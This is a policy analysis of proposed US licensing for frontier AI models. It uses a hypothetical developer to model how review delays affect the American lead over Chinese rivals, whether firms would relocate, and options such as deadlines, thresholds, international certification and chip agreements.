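Suppose Tern, the imaginary Californian developer, finishes a new generation of its model every six months, starting in month 0. A Chinese rival matches each generation six months later, just as Tern releases the next. Congress then passes a licensing law, and the regulator takes three months to decide each application.

The table shows when Tern can release each model and how far ahead of its rival it is. In the second column, only the first application causes a delay. In the third, every application causes a delay, but Tern works on the next model while it waits. In the last, Tern cannot start a model until the regulator has approved the previous one.

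| Generation (rival's release) | One delay | Every time, work continues | Every time, work stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (month 6) | Month 3, 3 months ahead | Month 3, 3 months ahead | Month 3, 3 months ahead |
| 2 (month 12) | Month 6, 6 months ahead | Month 9, 3 months ahead | Month 12, level |
| 3 (month 18) | Month 12, 6 months ahead | Month 15, 3 months ahead | Month 21, 3 months behind |
| 4 (month 24) | Month 18, 6 months ahead | Month 21, 3 months ahead | Month 30, 6 months behind |

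A single delay halves Tern's lead for one generation. If the delay repeats every generation without accumulating, the lead stays at half. If the delays accumulate, Tern's lead after *n* generations is 6 − 3*n* months, so it is gone by the second generation.

So the result depends mainly on whether Tern can keep working while it waits. If it needs a licence to release a model, it can usually keep working, and could even use the unreleased model in its own research. A licence for training might leave Tern's chips idle unless it applied early enough. The SAFE AI draft's limits on capability growth would have an effect closest to the one in the last column, because they would slow the work itself.

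The table also assumes that Tern's delays don't slow the rival. If half of the rival's progress depended on seeing Tern's models, each three-month delay would set the rival back by six weeks. In the last column, it would then catch up at the fourth generation instead of the second. If all its progress depended on Tern's models, it would never catch up.

Even a delay that doesn't accumulate from one release to the next could be expensive for Tern. Without a licensing requirement, Tern always sells a better product than its rival. If each release has to wait three months, the rival matches Tern's best product for three months out of every six, probably at a much lower price. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, lists Fable 5 at $50 for a million tokens of output (the fragments of text that a model processes) and DeepSeek's V4 Pro at $3.48. The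 newer Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

The harm to national security would be smaller, because Tern would still finish each model six months before its rival and the American government could use the model during the review.

The actual gap may be shorter than six months. By Raschka's dates, Claude Fable 5.1 came out on about 1 September. If every American developer had needed three more months, a model that good would have reached customers on about 1 December, four weeks after Kimi K3.1 Pro became available to download. American developers would still have been ahead in hacking, where the lag is six to seven months. The June order against Anthropic lasted only 18 days, too short to change either comparison much.

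### Chinese developers have reviews of their own

China's 2023 rules for generative AI require algorithm filings and security assessments, and tell companies to uphold "core socialist values". Abiri notes that the government dropped a requirement in an earlier draft that every service get prior approval. Abiri also cites the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang, who thinks China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

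A company tests its own chatbot and submits the results to China's internet regulator. Technical requirements from 2024 call for at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of that year, so companies can clearly pass the process. It deals mostly with what a chatbot might tell the public about politics and other sensitive subjects.

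These reviews can delay a launch in China, but they do much less to slow a Chinese developer that wants customers in Brazil or publishes its weights for anyone to download, which is the competition American developers worry about.

Chinese companies sometimes hold back their own models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners. The model had scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on a test of finding known software flaws. By mid-October Epoch AI was listing it as an open-weight model, so the restriction lasted about two months at most. In eNCA's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, says that if models as capable as Mythos are risky, "China will also not want them to be open". If the Chinese government agreed, the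 displacement argument would be considerably weaker, but China's rules don't yet require such models to stay closed.

### Could Chinese developers use the opening?

A Chinese company that wanted to serve all of Tern's lost customers would need far more chips than it has. Chinese companies also have less money to buy them. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

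But the developer of an open model doesn't have to serve customers itself. American cloud companies can download the weights and run them on American chips, so a shortage of Chinese chips does little to limit how many people use a Chinese model. The shortage still limits how quickly the developer can train its next model, and if American hosts keep most of the revenue, the added users bring the developer little money for research.

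Experience suggests that scarce computing power slows Chinese developers less than one might expect. Abiri points out that the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Yet the measured gap between the two countries' models narrowed sharply that year.

Conditions may be getting harder for Chinese developers. In November, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described the US government and American laboratories clamping down on methods these developers had long relied on. The government did this through the new rule on rented computing power. If the rule works, the American lead could grow in 2027 even with a licensing law in force, and it would be difficult to tell how much licensing had reduced that lead.

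### Learning from American models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese developers of distilling their models, which means training other models on their answers. If Chinese progress depends heavily on distillation, a licensing rule that kept an American model off the market would slow Chinese developers too, because they could not train on that model's answers.

In the late summer of 2026, for more than two months after Kimi K3, Chinese companies released only lighter, cheaper models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released new flagships. According to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site Ifeng, many people took this as confirmation that Chinese developers needed distillation, because Anthropic had recently strengthened its defences against it.

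佘 disagrees, pointing out that Moonshot released the much better Kimi K3.1 Pro in October with those defences in place. Moonshot attributes K3's improvement to changes in the model's design, which it could not have copied from another model's answers. The company has an obvious interest in this explanation, and it might have trained K3.1 Pro partly on answers collected earlier. On the other hand, two months without a flagship is not long. The episode suggests that distillation helps but Chinese developers can make progress without much of it.

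Chinese developers can also learn from published research and by hiring people who have worked at American companies. Requiring a licence to release a model would leave both routes open. It would probably slow Chinese developers less than American ones, so it would still shorten the American lead, though by less than the length of the delay.

### Abiri's case against racing, and an answer

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri rejects the idea that a country should give up AI safety rules to stay ahead. Abiri argues that giving them up makes sense only if a lead gained through speed lasts, if rules slow developers enough to matter, and if being first improves security more than hasty deployment harms it.

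Abiri thinks leads don't last, so a country that dropped its safety rules to gain a few months would soon lose its lead and still be without the rules. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025.

A defender of the race could answer that a comparison ending in February 2025 catches the gap near its smallest. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. American developers have since stayed months ahead through several generations by repeatedly renewing a temporary lead, and a licence could interrupt that. Delay also matters more when the lead is short. A three-month review would use up most of a four-month lead but little of a five-year one.

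Abiri assesses whether rules slow developers partly by citing companies that say good governance made their work easier, and studies of environmental regulation. But a licence shortens Tern's lead by making it wait for approval, so Abiri's evidence applies much better to a duty to publish a safety framework than to a licence.

Abiri is more persuasive on security. Laboratories that race create dangerous capabilities sooner, and rivals acquire them within months. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. If an American developer rushes out a better hacking model, anyone may be able to download a similar one sooner.

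The counterargument is that defenders need the lead that closed models have over open ones. AISI describes this lead as time to prepare, because companies can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before criminals have something similar. A licence that kept a model from everyone for three months of a six-month lead would halve that time. Officials could avoid much of this loss by giving hospitals, banks and software companies access during the review, as Anthropic's trusted partners had access to Mythos 5 in late June.

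Abiri shows that no country can expect to win the AI race first and regulate later. But a short-lived lead can still be worth protecting, and Abiri's argument doesn't show that a licence would leave that lead intact.

### Did customers switch after June 2026?

After the June order, many people predicted that customers would turn to China. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) reported CNBC's view that the restrictions might inadvertently help Chinese companies, and *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI* (Lo, 2026), a newspaper column, made the same case. Investors seemed to agree, as Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30 percent on the first trading day after the order. But the company had also just released GLM-5.2, and either event could have moved the price.

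The most common evidence of switching comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. According to eNCA, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55 percent in January to 33 percent in June. But the order came only on 12 June, so it can't explain most of that fall. Gülen (2026) had already reported a Chinese majority in February, in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter*. Asplund instead reports that Chinese models grew from a small fraction in March to over half by the summer, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*. The two may have counted different models, but in both accounts the rise began well before the order.

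Price explains the timing of the move to Chinese models better than licensing does. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that companies were already leaving expensive models for cheaper Chinese ones, since most office work doesn't need the best model. One executive said the cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less. This shift happened without a licensing law, so licensing didn't cause it.

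OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. a16z, a venture capital firm, reported in late 2025 that OpenRouter handled about 1 trillion tokens a day, compared with 8.6 trillion for OpenAI's own service for developers. OpenRouter's customers can change models easily, and many look for the lowest price. Its revenue per token fell by about 60 percent as Chinese models displaced others, so a large share of its tokens brings in less money than the share suggests.

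Some customers said the order had changed their thinking. The founder of a music start-up told AFP that losing Fable was a "powerful moment" for considering open models. Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* reported that Microsoft and other companies were weighing how to offer Chinese models on their platforms. These are signs of interest, but no published figures separate customers who left because of the order from those who left to save money.

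In July, nearly 200 American start-ups sent President Trump a letter asking him not to ban Chinese open models, warning that a ban would put hundreds of start-ups out of business (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). They had a reason to exaggerate, but the letter shows that some American businesses already depend on Chinese models. That would make it easier for others to switch if a licence kept the best American models off the market for months.

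## How heavy a licence must be before leaving pays, and how its design matters

A developer has a financial reason to leave only if the licence costs it more than the move would. With every term in dollars per year, leaving pays if

*C* + *D* + *R* > *M* + *T* + *S* + *K*

The left side is the cost of the licence:

- *C* is compliance, meaning staff, tests and paperwork.
- *D* is the profit the developer loses while it waits for decisions.
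- *R* is the chance that officials refuse a model, multiplied by the profit a refusal would cost.

The right side is the cost of moving:

- *M* is the extra cost of data centres in the new country.
- *T* is the profit lost while the new sites and staff are not yet working.
- *S* is the profit from home customers whom the developer gives up.
- *K* is the chance that the home government cuts off chips or freezes property, multiplied by the loss.

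The left side counts only the costs that moving removes. If Tern, the imaginary Californian developer, trains abroad but still needs a licence to sell in the United States, it saves nothing, no matter how heavy the licence is.

### Putting numbers on the terms

Tern's $3 billion in revenue is small for a frontier developer in late 2026, so suppose it has grown to the size of Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue was $16.956 billion in the third quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), or about $68 billion a year at that rate. About a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to the Chinese news site 东方财富网 (2026, *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场*). With the same split, Tern's American sales would be about $45 billion a year.

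When Tern loses a sale, it saves some computing costs, but it still has to pay its researchers and honour its data-centre contracts. If each lost dollar of sales reduces its profit by 50 cents, Tern has $34 billion of annual profit at stake worldwide, $23 billion of it in the United States.

Published estimates of compliance costs are vague. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) calls them "a small fraction" of development costs but gives no figure. The working assumption here is $100 million a year, enough to pay 200 people $500,000 each.

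Drug regulation offers a precedent for review times. A 1938 law gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and Congress raised the limit to 180 days in 1962, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI. Belfield expects a company to do a frontier training run only once or twice a year, so in this example Tern applies twice a year.

Assume also that Tern loses 10 percent of its sales while it waits. Two 60-day reviews take up a third of the year and cost it $1.1 billion. Two 180-day reviews take up nearly the whole year and cost it $3.4 billion. Finally, suppose officials refuse one application in 20, and each refusal costs Tern 30 percent of its profit for six months. That adds an expected $0.5 billion. In total, the licence costs $1.7 billion a year with 60-day reviews and $4.0 billion with 180-day reviews.

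On the other side, the main expense is computing. Foxconn's chairman puts a site with Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips at up to $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. About $32 billion of that is server racks. Electricity adds $1.3 billion a year. Epoch AI converts such prices into yearly costs by taking 24 percent of the price of servers and 13 percent of that of buildings, which covers wear and the cost of capital. On that basis, a gigawatt costs Tern about $11 billion a year, including electricity.

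The price per gigawatt is uncertain. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports late-2025 estimates of $35 billion from the broker Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia.

### Only the training run moves

Suppose the law requires a licence to train in the United States. Tern moves one gigawatt of training to Abu Dhabi and uses its American site to serve customers instead. Assume the foreign site costs 20 percent more, or $2.2 billion a year. Assume also that each year there is a 5 percent chance that Washington makes Tern stop using the site, which would cost Tern a year's spending on it. That risk adds an expected $0.6 billion a year. Tern keeps its American sales, and it loses no time because it keeps training at home under licence until the new site is ready.

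Moving therefore costs $2.8 billion a year, so Tern would stay under the 60-day licence but leave under the 180-day one. This result is sensitive to the assumptions, which the table changes one at a time, with amounts in billions of dollars a year. One row gives Tern OpenAI's revenue, which was on track to exceed $40 billion a year, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). However, OpenAI and Anthropic count sales through cloud partners differently.

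| Assumption changed | 60-day licence | 180-day licence | Moving | Does moving pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 4.0 | 2.8 | Only with 180-day reviews |
| Tern loses 30 percent of sales while it waits | 4.0 | 10.8 | 2.8 | Yes, with either |
| The host country gives Tern free electricity | 1.7 | 4.0 | 1.5 | Yes, with either |
| Tern has OpenAI's revenue | 1.1 | 2.4 | 2.8 | No |
| A lost dollar of sales costs 15 cents of profit | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.8 | No |
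| Chips last only three years | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.2 | No |
| The American site stands empty | 1.7 | 4.0 | 13.8 | No |

Some of these changes are more plausible than others. A developer growing as fast as Anthropic would be unlikely to leave a site empty. It was so short of computing capacity in the third quarter that it bought $5.0 billion of it under short-term contracts.

The 10 percent figure for lost sales may be too low. Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent in a single quarter (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). If much of that growth depends on new models, a developer that has to wait to release each model could lose far more than 10 percent of its sales.

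However, the 20 percent premium depends on Tern planning ahead. Anthropic told investors that short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year deals. If Tern had to rent abroad at short notice and paid 50 percent more, moving would cost $6.1 billion and Tern would stay. Waiting for a new data centre would also be slow. Epoch AI assumes that even one with a finished roof needs another 150 days before it starts operating.

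A slow licence that covered only domestic training would therefore probably push some training runs abroad, though over several years rather than at once.

### The head office moves but sales continue

Suppose instead that the licence covers developers headquartered in the United States. Tern moves its head office to Toronto but keeps its American data centres and customers. Assume the move costs $1 billion a year, because some researchers refuse to relocate and projects fall behind.

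The larger cost is the risk that the president freezes Tern's American property. If a freeze cost Tern a year's worldwide profit, leaving would pay only if Tern put the yearly chance of a freeze below about 9 percent under the 180-day licence, or 2 percent under the 60-day licence. Redwood Research thinks the president probably would stop a leading developer from leaving, which would put the chance far above either limit. Officials could also hurt Tern less severely by pressing American cloud companies to drop its models. Anthropic made about 47 percent of its 2025 sales through partners such as Amazon and Google.

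If the licence covers every model sold in the United States, this move can never pay.

### The company gives up the home market

If Tern left the American market, it would lose $23 billion of profit a year to save at most $4.0 billion. It would also have to rebuild three gigawatts of capacity if it couldn't take its chips. At $47 billion a gigawatt, that would cost $141 billion, nearly all of the $146.6 billion that Anthropic had in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September.

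Tern might also have to keep paying for the computing it left behind. Anthropic, for example, has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Only part of that sum would be lost if it left, because some of the computing sites may be abroad and landlords could find other tenants for the rest.

Even if rebuilding cost nothing, the licence would have to take two thirds of Tern's worldwide profit before leaving paid. Compliance costs could not come close to that. Delay could do that much damage only if it kept Tern from improving its models for so long that most of its customers switched to other providers.

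The June 2026 order barred foreign customers from two Anthropic models for 18 days. A permanent ban covering every model would cost Tern about $11 billion a year, half of what it would lose by giving up its American customers, so leaving would not pay. Leaving would pay for a company that earns most of its money abroad. If only a third of Tern's sales were at home, the ban would cost it twice as much as leaving the home market. A French or British developer would be much closer to that position than an American one.

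### Sales, companies or territory

Legislators can change these sums by choosing what the licence applies to. If it applies to sales in the United States, Tern gains nothing by moving any of its work abroad. But Americans may then be the last to get new models, and the licence doesn't cover models that Tern never sells.

A licence on companies covers those unsold models, but puts domestic developers at a disadvantage against foreign ones.

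A licence that applies by territory is the cheapest for companies to escape, but it is also the easiest to inspect, because officials can visit the site. It also covers foreign companies that rent chips located in the United States, which a licence on domestic companies would miss.

A law that covers both sales and companies would make the first two moves pointless, so Tern would have to comply or give up its home market. The law would also require foreign developers that sell in the United States to show American officials how they trained their models. Those developers' governments might object, or demand the same from American companies.

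### The threshold

A high threshold exempts universities and start-ups, for which moving is cheapest. If Tern were still a small company that rented chips for a $420 million training run, paying 20 percent more abroad would cost it an extra $84 million. A licence with $100 million of compliance costs would push that run abroad even if it caused no delay.

A high threshold creates a different problem, because developers may find ways to build dangerous models below it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the legal research institute LawAI, describes how a similar gap in coverage ruined the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress expected people to copy music on digital tape recorders and made their manufacturers pay royalties. But its definition of a digital recording left out music stored on computer hard drives. When the record industry sued the maker of an early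 MP3 player, the court held that the law didn't cover the device, and acknowledged that its decision would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

Legislators can let the regulator designate individual models below the threshold, as the EU does. Developers would then be less certain whether they needed a licence, and a developer that expected its next model to need one might still plan to train it abroad.

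### A deadline for decisions

Cutting reviews from 180 days to 60 would save Tern $2.3 billion a year, enough to keep its training run at home under the original assumptions. The law must also settle what happens if officials miss the deadline. If a missed deadline lets the developer go ahead, an understaffed office could let a dangerous model through. If it means the application fails, the deadline doesn't protect the developer. Officials under pressure may also ask for more documents to restart the review period.

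*Certified Safe* suggests starting the review earlier, on the model of American aircraft certification. The developer would apply before training, giving a timeline, an estimate of how the model's capabilities will grow, and its security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements the model must meet before release, and the developer would plan an experiment for each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. A successful developer would receive a document stating how it may deploy the model and what safety measures it must maintain.

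This would shorten the wait after training, because the two sides would already have agreed on the tests. But it would also add a decision before training, when delay can leave chips idle. At $11 billion a year, each idle day at a one-gigawatt site would cost Tern $30 million. The regulator would also have to write a complete list of requirements and find reliable experiments for all of them, which *Certified Safe* lists among the main obstacles to its proposal.

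### Internal use

Officials cannot easily see what a company does with an unreleased model. *Certified Safe* therefore recommends oversight from early development onwards and stronger protection for whistleblowers, to cover models that a company never sells.

Such rules can slow research. Tern would lose early sales, and it could not use a model awaiting approval to help build the next one. The regulator would also need strict security, because it would hold secrets about unreleased models that rivals and foreign governments would like to steal.

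### Certifying countries

One country acting alone can make leaving expensive, but it can't stop another from offering lighter rules. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers check whether customers are complying and cut off those that aren't. It warns that the scheme depends on many countries adopting it, because AI development could otherwise move to places with less oversight.

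*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To qualify, a country would have to adopt minimum standards and show that it can enforce them. One version would require licences for frontier models, for the companies that train them, and for large data centres, which could not serve unlicensed developers. Members would ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting advanced chips to them.

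Aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments supervise air safety. If a country falls short, the American aviation authority can ban that country's airlines from flying to the United States. Each government regulates its own airlines, but has to do it well enough for other governments to let them in.

Tern would save little by moving to a certified country, because it would need a similar licence there. It would lose customers in every member country if it moved to an uncertified one. If members bought 90 percent of its output, that move would reduce its profit by $31 billion a year, compared with $23 billion if it lost only the American market.

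Countries without frontier developers would join to keep their access to AI products and chips, and the organisation could monitor companies for governments that lack the staff. Countries with frontier developers could do their own inspections, which would reduce the risk of secrets leaking to rivals.

Trager and colleagues also try to solve a common problem with sanctions, which is that each government would rather leave the cost of imposing them to others. Under their proposal, a country would have to impose the trade restrictions to be certified, so a member that kept buying from an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate.

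This also makes the system fragile. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if one important market left, others could leave in turn. They also note that powerful countries disagree more about AI than about aviation or the spread of nuclear weapons, and that some may use inspections to learn a rival's secrets.

Enforcement would be harder than for aircraft, which have to land in the countries they serve. A customer can use a foreign model over the internet, and it is rarely possible to tell from a product which model helped design it. If China were uncertified, a strict ban on products that relied on its AI could cover a large share of its exports. Few governments would accept that, so members would probably limit the ban to AI services.

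### An agreement on chips

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their rules for frontier AI. The agreement could begin with the few countries that control the supply, chiefly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each controlled item in nuclear trade has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

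| | Certifying countries | Agreement on chips |
|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Most large markets | A few supplier countries |
| What an uncertified host loses | AI exports to members, and possibly chips | New advanced chips |
| Main gap | Models used over the internet | Chips already installed, smuggled or made in China |

The chip agreement would be easier to start and to enforce, because customs officers can stop a server more easily than a model. But it would take effect slowly, since installed chips would keep working, and it couldn't prevent small training runs like the one for DeepSeek's V3.

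Some people doubt that chips are the best place to start. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, a paper summarised by LawAI, compared nine policy areas, partly by how easily companies could exploit differences between countries. It found strong benefits from international rules on cloud providers and model evaluations, but lower or mixed benefits from rules on chip distribution.

A chip agreement also does little to restrain the United States, which has the most frontier developers. If it dropped its licensing rules, the other suppliers could in theory refuse to sell it chips. But they need American technology to make those chips, and Taiwan, Japan and South Korea also rely on American military support.
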